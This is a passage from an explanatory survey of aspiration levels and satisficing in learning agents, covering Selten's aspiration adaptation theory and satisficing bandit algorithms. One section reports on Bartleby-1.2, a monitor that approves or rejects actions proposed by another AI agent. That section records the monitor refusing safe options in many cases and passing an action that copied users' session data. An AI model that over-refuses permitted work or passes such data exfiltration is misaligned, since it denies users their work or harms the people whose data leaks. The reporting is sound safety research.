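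b × Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b × Σ<sub>a</sub> ∇π(a) = b × ∇ Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π(a) ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a). The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and therefore the baseline term is zero.

Suppose the agent currently chooses the option that pays 10 half the time and the option that pays 7 the other half, and that raising a single number, θ, makes the first option more likely. The gradient is then +0.5 for the option that pays 10 and −0.5 for the option that pays 7.

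| Baseline | Change in θ after a payoff of 10 | Change in θ after a payoff of 7 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.00 | −3.50 | +0.75 |
| 6 | +2.00 | −0.50 | +0.75 |
| 8.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 12 | −1.00 | +2.50 | +0.75 |

With a baseline of 12, both options pay less than the baseline, but the option paying 7 falls further short, so on average the agent still moves towards the better one. In a Bush–Mosteller agent, the effects of a high level do not cancel, because payoffs above and below the level change the choice probabilities by different formulas.

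Programmers use a baseline because it makes the updates less erratic. With a baseline of 8.5, the average payoff in the example, the agent makes the same change whichever option it tries. With a baseline of 0, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever option it tries, and if it learns in large steps, it could settle on the worse option after an unlucky start. The proof covers the average update, so individual runs can still turn out differently.

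Developers often train language models with a baseline of this kind. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program or another model scores them, and the average score becomes the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the baseline is 0.25. Training then makes each correct answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

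This average includes each answer's own score, so the proof does not apply exactly. With eight independent answers, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to seven-eighths. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes how much each question counts. A correct answer then gets a weight of about 2.6 in the update if it is the only correct one among eight, but a weight of 1 if four of the eight are correct.

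The group average rises as the model improves, but it does not mark a point at which an answer is good enough. If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average and training changes nothing, just as if all eight were right. An answer that scores 0.9 becomes less likely if the group averages 0.95, and one that scores 0.2 becomes more likely if the group averages 0.1. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the first answer would become more likely and the second less likely. Even if the group average falls, training still favours higher scores on average.

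### Learning with expectations and comparisons

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulated agents to investigate why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They replaced the ordinary reward r with

c<sub>1</sub> × r + c<sub>2</sub> × (r − Q) + c<sub>3</sub> × (r − ρ)

Q is the agent's current estimate of how much reward an action will bring in the long run, and ρ is the agent's aspiration level. The agent updates Q with an averaging rule as it gains experience, so the middle term depends on the agent's own past results. The designer chooses ρ and the three weights.

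The agents moved around a grid of 49 squares, looking for food worth 1 point per step. They lost a point on a few squares, and others were hard to leave. In one task, an agent that found the food could stay there. In another, the food sent it to a random square, so it had to learn the way to the food from everywhere. In a third, the agent could stay, but the food moved every 1,250 steps. The researchers searched for the best settings for each type of agent and compared how much ordinary reward the agents collected.

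| Task | Ordinary reward only | Expectations only | Comparison only | Expectations and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the food and stay | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Find it again and again | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Follow moving food | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made the agents explore. All estimates start at zero. With a level of 0.9, every visit to an empty square brings −0.9, so the estimate for that square falls below zero and unvisited squares look better. An agent with only the ordinary reward gets 0 on an empty square and has no reason to prefer a new one, so it wanders at random until it finds the food.

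When the food moves, the comparing agent also gives up the old place sooner. Dubey and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares and a level of 0.95. The ordinary agent learns to value the food square at 100, the total future reward it expects there, with later rewards discounted. Once the food has gone, it takes many visits without food to lower this estimate. The comparing agent values the square at only 5, and each visit without food gives it a reward of −0.95, so it soon leaves. An agent that also compares rewards with its expectations leaves even sooner.

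In a task that never ends, subtracting a fixed level from every reward lowers the value of all policies equally, so the best policy stays the same. In the simple learning method used here, subtracting a fixed level is algebraically equivalent to keeping the ordinary rewards and starting with higher estimates, a common way to encourage exploration. Dubey and colleagues also tested high starting estimates and concluded that these could not account for the benefits of comparison. Because the two methods are equivalent when the level is fixed, any difference must come from the particular starting values they tried or from the other parts of the reward.

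The best level was 0.9 in a task where the agent could stay with the food and 0.05 in one where it had to keep finding it again. With a level of −0.1, an agent would be content on empty squares and would probably never find the food. On a larger grid of 169 squares, where rewards were rarer, some agents with a level of only 0.001 eventually began to avoid the food, or took three steps to reach it when one would have done. Eating sent them back to squares they had visited so often that the estimates for those squares had become very negative.

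In a simpler version of the large grid, Dubey and colleagues reduced this aversion by lowering the level by 10% halfway through the agent's life, which raised its average total from 132 to 145. They chose the timing and size of the cut, so this does not show that a level based on the agent's results would have done as well. Adding expectations also helped, because an agent that expects a bad result from an empty square and gets 0 does better than it expected, which keeps its estimate of that square from falling too far.

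Dubey and colleagues treat the modified reward as a rough measure of the agent's happiness at each moment. By this measure, the agents that collected the most food went through a moderate amount of unhappiness. When the task was to find food repeatedly, the comparing agent was unhappy at first but became happier as it learned where to go.

The dissatisfaction lasted when the level was too high or the options were too similar. In one test, the agents chose among ten options with random payoffs. The best option averaged 1 and the other nine averaged between 0.87 and 0.97, while individual payoffs had a standard deviation of 1. Comparison did not improve performance, and the agents remained dissatisfied. A level that separates an average of 1 from one of 0.97 has to lie between them, so almost half the payoffs from even the best option would fall below it.

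## Selten's aspiration adaptation theory for several goals

The averaging rule moves a single aspiration level. An agent with several goals also has to decide which of its levels to move, and that choice can affect the outcome more than the speed of adjustment does. Selten and the economist Heinz Sauermann published a theory of such choices in German in 1962, as a model of how firms decide. Selten restated it more formally in English in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996), and a journal version followed in 1998.

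### Goals that cannot be traded off

The theory assumes that the agent cannot convert its goals into one another. For example, a small ferry company might care about profit and safety and score each from 0 to 3, listing profit first. It can run three timetables. Plan X has many crossings with minimal crews and scores (3,1). Plan Y is a compromise and scores (2,2). Plan Z has few crossings, full crews and long maintenance breaks, and scores (1,3).

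Hegelich and colleagues object to the common method of giving each goal a weight and picking the plan with the highest weighted sum, because a large enough gain in speed or output can then make up for any loss of safety. They also point out that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Plan Y is a borderline case. With a weight of p on profit and s on safety, the plans score 3p + s, 2p + 2s and p + 3s. Y's score is the average of the other two, so Y ties with them if the weights are equal and loses to X or Z otherwise.

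Without weights, the company can rank one plan above another only if the first is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. None of the three plans beats another this way, so the company needs a different way to choose. Selten proposes a procedure that starts from the company's present aspiration level.

### The grid and the three rules

The company's two scales form a grid of 16 points. Its aspiration level is one of these points, such as (2,3), which requires at least 2 on profit and at least 3 on safety. As in Simon's model, a plan is good enough only if it meets the required level on every goal. The company doesn't know in advance which points are feasible, but it can check any one of them.

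Each point on the grid comes with two preferences. The urgency order ranks the goals by how much the agent wants to raise them from that point. The retreat variable is the goal whose level the agent lowers if the point is not feasible. Both can vary across the grid. The company might put profit first when its profit level is 0 and safety first when profit is comfortable.

The retreat variable need not be the least urgent goal. A company may be more eager to raise profit than safety, but still prefer to give up some profit when it has to give up something.

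From its starting level, the agent follows three rules:

1. If the level is not feasible, lower the retreat variable by one step and check again.
2. If the level is feasible and the agent can raise at least one goal by a step without losing feasibility, raise the most urgent of those goals by one step.
3. If the level is feasible and no such step is possible, stop and carry out a plan that meets the level.

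Suppose the ferry company starts at (2,3). No plan meets both goals at that level, so the company has to retreat. If safety is the retreat variable, it lowers its aspiration level to (2,2), which Y meets. It then tries to raise profit to (3,2) or safety back to (2,3), finds that neither is feasible, and runs Y. If profit is the retreat variable, it lowers the level to (1,3), finds no feasible improvement, and runs Z.

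The same company with the same plans and initial demands therefore ends up with a different timetable depending on which goal it gives up first, and it never compares Y with Z. In his 2011 lecture, Selten noted that someone with a utility function would have to test whether another stopping point was better, whereas his decision makers stop at the first one they reach.

### One bad month

An agent normally starts each period with the level it reached in the last one, so a temporary problem can change its behaviour permanently. Suppose safety is the retreat variable, profit is the most urgent goal, and the company begins at (2,2), running Y. One month, crew illness leaves X as the only timetable it can run, and the next month everyone is back.

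| Month | Available plans | Movement of the level | Plan carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | stays at (2,2) | Y |
| 2 | X | (2,2) → (2,1) → (3,1) | X |
| 3 | X, Y, Z | stays at (3,1) | X |

In the second month the company lowers its safety level because it has no alternative. The new aspiration level, (2,1), leaves room for more profit, so the company raises its profit level to 3. In the third month it could run Y again, but Y no longer meets the profit level. X does, and the company cannot feasibly raise either goal from (3,1), so it keeps running X, the less safe timetable.

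A different order of priorities would not have prevented this. If safety had been the most urgent goal, the company would have tried to raise it in the second month, failed, and raised profit instead. If profit had been the retreat variable, the company would have cut its profit level to 0 without any effect, since X fails on safety. It would then have had to lower safety and would again have finished at (3,1). When only one plan is available, the rules always lead to that plan's scores.

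The company returns to Y only if something else disturbs it, for example if X is unavailable for a month. Bad months of the same kind can also add up. For example, the company might have a longer row of timetables, each a step more profitable and a step less safe than the one before. If the only timetable left in each bad month is the next one in the row, the safety level falls by one step each time and stays down in the ordinary months between. This fall is drift unless somebody decided that the company should become less safe.

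The company could avoid this by returning to (2,2) at the start of every month instead of keeping the level it had reached. It would then run Y whenever Y was available. But if Y became permanently unavailable, the company would have to repeat the retreat every month, which is wasteful when checking feasibility is slow or expensive.

### Decision resources and risk

Checking whether a level is feasible usually takes resources, and Selten extended the theory to cover this. A search can use up the time left to respond to an emergency, for example. As Hegelich and colleagues summarise it, the extension classifies levels as feasible, potentially feasible or recognisably infeasible. The agent retreats only when its level has become recognisably infeasible, a principle Selten called cautious optimism.

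Suppose the ferry company's planner has five days to find a timetable that meets (2,3). After two days without success, the level is still potentially feasible, so she keeps it and goes on looking. Cautious optimism stops her from lowering her demands merely because she has not found a plan yet. It would not have helped in the bad month, when she could see at once that only X was left. The remaining time can also be a goal with its own level. If she insisted on keeping one day in reserve, that requirement would compete with profit and safety.

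Selten also described a simpler routine for decisions that recur every period. For each option, the agent checks only whether choosing it would raise, lower or preserve the current level of each goal.

The theory treats risk as another goal. The agent sets a level for a cash reserve or a safety margin, just as it does for profit, instead of multiplying losses by their probabilities. In his lecture, Selten gives the example of a financial institution that chooses the highest default rates on its investments that it wants to be able to survive. Its managers only have to decide whether they should prepare for a default rate of 20%, without estimating how likely it is.

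Choosing a limit is much easier than judging a full probability distribution, but it treats everything beyond that limit alike. An institution that prepares for 20% has only whatever protection against 25% its other goals happen to provide, even if 25% is nearly as likely. The safety margin is a goal like any other, so it can also be the retreat variable, in which case the institution reduces it first when its demands conflict.

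### The monopoly experiment

Rosenfeld and Kraus quote Selten as calling the theory "a useful point of departure" that would probably need extensive experiments before it fitted observed behaviour. Testing it was difficult because experimenters have to observe people's goals and aspiration levels as well as their final decisions. *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch, 2012) solved this by having participants run a simulated company through software that asked for their goals and aspiration levels.

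The 63 participants each managed a monopoly for fifty periods and tried to earn as much total profit as possible. They knew which variables influenced which others, in which direction, and whether the effect was delayed, but not how large the effects were. For instance, neglecting product quality could raise profit at first but reduce it later, once customers had noticed.

Participants chose the variables they wanted to control, such as current profit, quality, brand awareness or unit cost, and did not have to set prices or budgets directly. They could also combine several variables into a new one. They then set an aspiration level for each, and the computer showed them whether the levels were feasible together and whether they could be improved. Selten compared this to senior managers asking their departments what is possible. Participants could change their goals and levels as often as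 they liked before moving on to the next period.

In 92% of cases, participants ended a period with goals that included more than one variable. Selten considered a set of goals adequate if it allowed the participant to control profit, quality and brand awareness, because neglecting any of these would cause trouble later. The more often participants used adequate goals, the more they tended to earn. The most successful participant used them in every period and earned over 94% of the profit that an optimiser with full knowledge of the market could have made.

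Participants who kept the same goals for longer also earned more. This doesn't prove that keeping the same goals raises earnings, because people whose company is doing well have little reason to change their goals.

Selten and colleagues also tested three predictions, derived from the theory's rules, about how participants adjust their aspiration levels. If an aspiration level is feasible and improvable, the participant should raise the level for exactly one goal. If it is not feasible, the participant should lower the level for exactly one goal. If it is feasible but not improvable, the participant should go on to the next period. Participants' behaviour agreed strongly with these predictions.

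The share of correct predictions, or hit rate, is not enough to judge such a test. A theory that allowed every possible change would always be right and would tell us nothing. Selten therefore subtracted the share of all possible changes that the prediction allows. Someone who changed levels at random would score about zero on this measure, and a perfect score would be close to 1. In his lecture he described the corrected results as high for the monopoly and for a second experiment, about investment. Selten, in *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung*, gives the averages for the investment experiment:

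| Prediction | Hit rate | Share of changes allowed | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise exactly one level | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Lower exactly one level | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Go on to the next period | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

These scores are good evidence that people change one level at a time and stop when no improvement is possible, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. The predictions concern how many levels a person changes and in which direction, so they don't test whether people have an urgency order or a fixed choice of what to give up. All three predictions also depend on whether a person's levels are feasible and can be improved, and the software told participants this. People who had to find it out for themselves might behave less regularly.

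*Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (2008), an earlier summary by the same three researchers, reports that many participants reached a point where their levels hardly changed for several periods, and that these participants tended to be more successful. A few of them then departed from the theory by searching for a more profitable stopping point. They could compare stopping points because they had an overall aim, total profit. The ferry company at (3,1) has no such aim, and none of the three rules would lead it to try (2,2) again.

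### Retreat without a lower limit

The downward rule also has no lower limit except the bottom of the grid. This may be acceptable for a firm choosing among ordinary business plans, because one of the plans is usually to carry on as before. But it is dangerous for an agent that must pick from a short list it did not draw up, such as a program offered only destructive actions.

One idea for a limit came from Otwin Becker, an economist in Selten's circle. In 1967 he described a household's decisions as the work of two parts. One proposes purchases in order of urgency, and the other, the administrator, rejects any purchase that would take the household's reserves below a minimum. Hegelich and colleagues draw on Becker's model for their program Bartleby-1.2, published in November 2026 and named after the clerk in a Herman Melville story who declines his employer's requests.

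The program gives each goal a floor. When the retreat variable reaches its floor and the aspiration level is still not feasible, the program lowers the other goals, usually starting with the least urgent, until they reach their floors. If every option is below the floor on at least one goal, the program rejects them all.

If the ferry company had a floor of 2 on safety, it would respond to the bad month by lowering its profit level to 0. X would still fail, so the company would cancel its crossings for the month. After a refusal, the design sets every level to its floor, here (0,2). When Y and Z returned, the company would raise its profit level step by step to (2,2) and run Y again. It would lose a month's income but keep its safety level.

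A floor doesn't prevent movements above it. If the company had started with Z, at (1,3), and one bad month had left only Y, it would have moved to (2,2) and stayed there. The floor of 2 permits this, even though the company could have regained the lost step of safety the next month.

### How the program chooses

Bartleby-1.2 is meant to approve or reject actions that another AI agent proposes to take on a computer system. Given a description of the situation and the proposed actions, a small language model scores each action from 0 to 4 on four goals: protecting the system and its data, staying within authorised access, leaving a record for later inspection, and getting the work done quickly. The adaptation rules then use these scores.

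The operator supplies the starting levels, the floors, the urgency order and the retreat variable. In one standard policy, the levels start at (4,4,3,3), the floors are (3,3,2,1), and speed is both the least urgent goal and the retreat variable. In one test, the program had to choose between deleting all the files in a live database and cracking the administrator's password. It scored the first action 0 for protecting the system and the second 0 for authorised access, so it refused both.

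The starting levels can determine which option is chosen even when every option meets the floors. Suppose a server shows suspicious traffic during a busy sales period. Isolating it scores about (4,4,4,2), and keeping it running with restrictions scores about (3,3,3,4). If the policy starts at (4,4,4,3) and lowers the level for speed first, the program isolates the server. If the policy starts at (3,3,3,4), the program keeps the server running with restrictions. The policy is not part of the scoring model's input, so the scores are the same under both policies. An operator can therefore trace each refusal to the specific scores that were below their floors.

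A model that never receives the policy cannot make this switch. Hegelich and colleagues show why. If a model is trained to estimate the probability that an action is right by minimising the average squared error, its best estimate is the share of training cases in which the action was right. If operators preferred isolation in half the cases, the estimate is 0.5. If they preferred it in 70% of cases, the model always chooses isolation, even for the operators who wanted the opposite.

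### The comparison with a policy in the prompt

Hegelich and colleagues also trained a second model in a simpler way, with the policy written into its prompt. It used the same underlying language model, training data and number of training steps, and it could also refuse, but it had no separate scores or adaptation rules. Four of the five authors work for Evercursion, the company behind Bartleby-1.2, and the fifth works for the insurer Allianz. They also wrote the main tests, and others have yet to check the results on their own cases.

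The researchers used one set of 352 tests and another of 200 that they had generated and locked before training. For policy changes, the table shows how often a model answered correctly under both policies.

| Task | 352 tests: Bartleby-1.2 | 352 tests: policy in prompt | 200 tests: Bartleby-1.2 | 200 tests: policy in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse when every option is destructive | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
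| Pick the safe option among dangerous ones | 71.3% | 85.0% | 47.5% | 60.0% |
| Follow a change of priorities | 97.9% | 72.9% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Follow a change of floors | 50.0% | 25.0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| All tests | 83.0% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 85.5% |

Bartleby-1.2 did better on the larger set and worse on the locked one, both overall and in following a change of priorities. The locked set is also a less strict test than it sounds, because the researchers corrected an error in how the program ordered the goals after Bartleby-1.2 had scored 51.5% on it. The same trained model scored 81.5% after the correction.

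A third model, which could refuse but received no policy, also rejected every destructive set of options, so refusal does not depend on Selten's rules. This model failed every test that involved a change of policy, as expected from the argument about averages.

Bartleby-1.2's main weakness was refusing when a safe option was available. It did so in 29% of such cases in the larger set and 50% in the locked set, compared with 15% and about 38% for the model with the policy in its prompt. The cause is partly the way it applies the floors. For each action it multiplies four factors, one per goal, of the form

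1 / (1 + e<sup>−10 × (score − floor)</sup>)

With a floor of 3, a score of 3.3 gives a factor of 0.95 and a score of 2.7 gives 0.05. An unfamiliar description can easily shift a score that much, and one low factor is enough to reject an action that is fine on the other three goals. These mistakes are overcautious, and neither model approved a dangerous action in this part of the larger set. But an operator whose program refuses half of all solvable problems has a strong reason to lower the floors.

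Scores can also be too high, and then the floor offers no protection. In the larger set, the tests of changing floors used only four scenarios, each in twelve versions. Bartleby-1.2 got every version of two scenarios right and every version of the other two wrong. In one failure, it scored an action 3.95 for protecting the system, though the action copied data from users' live sessions to outside storage. The floor was 3, so the action passed. The rules worked as designed, but the score was wrong. Hegelich and colleagues therefore recommend combining the program with fixed technical restrictions that no score can override.

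The program's levels also became less accurate as it carried them from one decision to the next. In sequences of three decisions, their average error rose from 0.32 after the first to 0.78 after the third. The program got all three decisions right in 29 of 67 sequences, compared with 31 for a model that ignored earlier levels. The researchers had designed the second decision to depend on which goal the program had lowered in the first, but remembering the level brought no benefit because the policy stayed the same throughout these sequences.

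Both models in the main comparison have 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny for a language model in 2026. A larger model would probably score the actions more accurately, but it might also follow a policy in its prompt more reliably. Hegelich and colleagues have not yet tested which of the two designs would gain more from a larger model.

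## How the level controls exploration, and what happens when it cannot be reached

In the monopoly experiment, software told participants whether their levels were feasible. A learning agent usually has to find this out by trying its options, and its level affects how long it keeps trying. Researchers study this with the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The agent chooses repeatedly among several options, each giving random rewards with a fixed but unknown average. It explores when it tries options it knows little about, and exploits when it sticks with one that has given high rewards.

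### Weighing results by experience

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi analysed a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing. It gives each option the value

share of past trials × (average reward so far − level)

and the agent always picks the option with the highest value. Suppose an agent has tried one option 80 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and another 20 times, with an average of 0.4.

| Level | Value of the first option | Value of the second option | Next choice |
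|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 | 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04 | second |
| 0.45 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01 | first |

At a level of 0.6, both options fall short, and the agent explores the second because it has less evidence against it. At 0.45, the first option is good enough, so the agent keeps it. Once an option meets the level, the rule also favours familiar options over promising ones. If the second option had averaged 0.7 and the level were 0.4, the values would be 0.08 for the first option and 0.06 for the second, and the agent would still choose the first.

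Multiplying every value by the total number of trials turns each one into a running total without changing the ranking. Each time the agent picks an option, that option's total changes by the reward minus the level. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (Ito, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) calls the accumulated shortfall "subjective regret". The agent can calculate subjective regret from its own rewards, whereas ordinary regret depends on the best option, which the agent doesn't know.

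If an option's true average reward is below the aspiration level, its value falls on average with every trial until another option overtakes it. An agent that simply picks the option with the highest observed average can instead get stuck on a worse one. If the better option starts with bad luck, its observed average may fall below the worse option's true average, and the agent may never return to it.

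### When good enough means best

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually settles on an option whose average reward is above the level, if there is one. If the level lies between the best and second-best averages, total regret also stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent continues. For options that pay 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.6, and a level of 0.7, their formula gives a limit of 4.9. For probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the limit is about 50, because the agent needs more trials to tell the options apart. The proof relies on some approximations, but regret stayed below the calculated limits in their simulations.

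Without such information, any algorithm that works well across bandit problems has regret that grows at least with the logarithm of the number of trials, because an option that looks worse may just have been unlucky and the agent has to keep rechecking it. A level of 0.7 makes the rechecking unnecessary once an option has clearly averaged more than 0.7. But designers rarely know such a level in advance, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call having it a type of "cheating".

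They add that regret also stays finite if the level starts elsewhere but settles between the two averages after a finite number of trials. The averaging rule does not ensure that the level settles there, which is how the earlier agent got stuck on the option that yields 7.

### Counting only the shortfall

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, need less prior knowledge because they count a loss only when the chosen option's true average is below the level. Their satisficing regret is the sum of these shortfalls. Suppose three options average 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the level is 0.6. Choosing the second adds 0.1 per round to ordinary regret but nothing to satisficing regret.

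By this measure, an agent can keep its regret below a constant whenever at least one option is above the level. A simple rule that achieves this is to choose the option with the highest average if that average meets the level, and otherwise to choose at random. Testing every option for a while and then committing to one does not achieve it. However long the test, there is a small chance of committing to the wrong option, which then adds the same regret in every later round.

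A constant can still be large. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi tested essentially the same rule on 100 options, with an aspiration level that only the best option met. The rule's regret rose quickly because it kept choosing at random, while the regret of risk-sensitive satisficing stayed small.

Michel and colleagues designed another algorithm, SAT-UCB, for cases in which nobody knows whether the level is feasible. For each option it calculates an upper confidence bound, which is the average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. After trying every option once, the agent follows three steps in each round:

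1. If any option's average meets the level, choose one of those options.
2. Otherwise, if any upper bound reaches the level, choose at random among the options whose bounds do.
3. Otherwise, choose the option with the highest upper bound.

The upper bounds are about 0.94 for the option with 80 trials and about 1.28 for the option with 20. With a level of 0.6, the agent chooses between them at random. With a level of 1.0, it tries the option with 20 trials, because only that one might still reach the level. After enough trials, both bounds are below 1.0 and the agent uses the third step, UCB1, an established method for finding the best option.

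SAT-UCB has constant satisficing regret if some option is above the level. If none is, its ordinary regret grows logarithmically, as it does for UCB1, which has no level. In an experiment with 20 options whose averages ran from 0 to 0.95, a level of 1.0 made SAT-UCB explore more than UCB1 at first, but it later caught up with UCB1.

Satisficing regret can be large when the level is only just feasible. With two options that average 0.8 and 0.6, the proven upper limit on SAT-UCB's satisficing regret is about 90 at a level of 0.7, 433 at 0.75 and over 13,000 at 0.79. These are worst-case limits, and Michel and colleagues don't know whether such a steep rise is unavoidable. A variant that skips the second step, SAT-UCB+, did better in their experiments, but they could not prove that its satisficing regret stays constant.

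### A level that no option meets

Risk-sensitive satisficing has nothing like SAT-UCB's third step. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, explain what it does instead by adding the level to every option's value. This leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

estimate = (1 − share of trials) × level + share of trials × average reward

The formula resembles a Bayesian estimate, which combines a prior belief with data. The prior is that every option yields exactly the level, and an option's own results are weighted in proportion to its share of the trials. In the example with a level of 0.6, the estimates are 0.52 for the first option and 0.56 for the second.

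When the agent abandons an option, that option's share of choices shrinks and its estimate moves back towards the level. Shinriki and colleagues simulated this with a level of 0.6 and two options that were rewarded with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The agent alternated between them for 100 rounds, which puts the estimate for the poorer option at about 0.4. If it chooses only the better option from then on, the estimate for the poorer one is 0.58 after 1,000 rounds, although the agent has kept all its data. This does no harm while another option is above the level, because the poorer option's estimate never rises above the level. Shinriki and colleagues suggest looking for the same effect in animals. If it exists, an animal that needs more food should also rate the feeding grounds it has abandoned more highly.

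If the level is 1.0 and no option pays every time, each option looks better the less the agent has tried it. The agent ends up choosing options in inverse proportion to their shortfalls, the amounts by which their payoff probabilities fall below 1.0. If two options pay with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4, so the agent picks the better option only two-thirds of the time and loses about 0.067 per round for as long as it runs. With eight options spaced evenly from 1/9 to 8/9, it would pick the best one 37% of the time and lose about 0.22 per round.

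Shinriki and colleagues tested eight options with randomly drawn probabilities and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. With the level fixed at 1.0, regret grew linearly.

### Lowering the level to fit the evidence

Their remedy recalculates the level before each choice, as long as even the best average is below the original level, S<sub>0</sub>. If r<sub>g</sub> is the highest average so far, and another option j has an average of r<sub>j</sub> after n<sub>j</sub> trials, the procedure is:

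1. For each option j, calculate D<sub>j</sub> = r<sub>j</sub> ln(r<sub>j</sub>/r<sub>g</sub>) + (1 − r<sub>j</sub>) ln((1 − r<sub>j</sub>)/(1 − r<sub>g</sub>)), which measures how far apart the two averages are.
2. Calculate τ<sub>j</sub> = e<sup>−n<sub>j</sub>D<sub>j</sub></sup>, which shrinks as evidence builds up that j is worse than the leader.
3. Calculate a candidate level, S<sub>j</sub> = r<sub>g</sub> + (r<sub>g</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>) × τ<sub>j</sub>/(1 − τ<sub>j</sub>).
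4. Use the highest candidate as the level, or S<sub>0</sub> if that is lower.

Suppose the rewards in the first example are all 0 or 1, so the second option has paid off 8 times in 20, and S<sub>0</sub> is 1.0. The ratio τ is the probability of those results if the second option's true average is 0.5, like the first option's, divided by their probability if it is 0.4. Here τ is 0.67. The level drops to 0.70, and the agent still explores the second option. After 60 trials of the second option with the same average, τ is 0.30 and the level is 0.54. The agent now goes back to the first option, whereas with a level of 1.0 it would still choose the second.

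Every recalculation starts from S<sub>0</sub> and the full record of results, so the cuts, unlike the letting agent's, don't build on one another, and the level can rise again if results improve. The level also stays above the best average observed. But the procedure sets no minimum level, so if every option is unacceptable to the principal, the agent will settle for the least bad one.

In the test with eight options, starting the level at 1.0 and adjusting it led to lower regret than keeping it at 1.0 or using SAT-UCB+. But the adjusting rule loses the guarantee of finite regret, because that proof requires a level between the best and second-best averages, and the adjusted level may fall outside that range. Nobody has proved that the rule's regret grows only logarithmically, as SAT-UCB's does when the level is out of reach. The simulations covered only rewards of 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities.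 SAT-UCB is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know whether a level can be reached, even if the adjusting rule may perform better.

### Limited budgets and changing conditions

Even a feasible level may be hard to maintain if the options use up a limited resource. Suppose one option averages 0.9 and costs €1 per round, another averages 0.5 and is free, and the total budget allows 50 cents per round. An agent that picks each with equal probability averages 0.7 throughout, which meets a level of 0.6. An agent that uses the expensive option until the money runs out earns the same total, but it averages 0.5 in the second half, 0.1 below the level.

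*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) presents an algorithm for such cases. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, takes the average of its choices as a candidate mix, and uses that mix until the results suggest that its reward is too low or its cost too high. It also holds back part of the budget, because random costs could exhaust it early. Satisficing regret is constant if a suitable mix exists. If none does, ordinary regret grows at about the same rate as it would under the learning algorithm alone. The design extends a method from *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024), which did the same for problems without budgets.

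All these guarantees assume that the options' averages stay the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) prove in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* that a single unannounced change generally makes constant satisficing regret impossible, even if some option is above the level at all times. The best achievable regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. An agent that reacts to a few bad results will sometimes abandon a good option that was only unlucky. The longer it runs, the more chances it has to make this mistake, so it has to wait for stronger evidence before it switches. Constant regret remains possible when one option meets the level throughout and no satisfactory option ever becomes unsatisfactory.

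Risk-sensitive satisficing can react much more slowly than this. Suppose that, after the 1,000 rounds in the earlier example, the better option's probability drops from 0.8 to 0.3. Its 950 trials built up a surplus of 190 over the level of 0.6, and each new trial removes only 0.3 on average. The agent will choose this option about 700 more times before trying the other again, even if the other has since become excellent. If the change came after 10,000 rounds, the delay would be about 6,700 trials. Ito and colleagues use a version that gradually discounts old trials, which should shorten such delays.

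### Tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, a designer may know what total return is good enough but not what to demand in each state along the way. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, calculate a level for each state s from a single overall target, G:

level in s = β × G + (1 − β) × Q(s)

Q(s) is the return the agent expects from its best action in state s. The weight β is (G − V)/G, where V is the agent's average return over recent episodes, and β is 0 once V reaches G.

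One of their tasks is to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, with a reward of 1 per step and a target of 195. If recent episodes have averaged 39, β is 0.8, and a state whose best action has an expected return of 50 gets a level of 166. No action there reaches that level, so the agent explores. Once the agent's average return reaches 195, the level in that state equals the best action's expected return, and exploration largely stops.

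Under the averaging rule, a run of bad results lowers the level. Here the overall target stays fixed, so bad results raise the levels in individual states and the agent starts exploring again. This keeps bad results from lowering the target, but it is a problem if the target cannot be reached. If the best possible return were 150, β would never fall below 0.23 and the agent would never stop exploring. The formula also ignores reward already collected, so late in an episode the level can exceed any return still obtainable. Some policies with a target return subtract that reward as they go.

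The agent learned the pole task faster than a standard deep-learning agent that explores at random. It also did better in a navigation task with 49 end points when the only reward was at a hard-to-reach end point. Both targets were known to be reachable, so these results don't show how the method performs with a target that can't be reached.

In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner use one level for a policy's average reward per step. Their agent estimates the effects of its actions rather than treating each policy as a separate option, which would be impractical because ten states with four actions each already allow more than a million policies. It then works out the best policy according to those estimates and follows it if its estimated average reward meets the level. Otherwise, the agent gathers more data on every action in every state.

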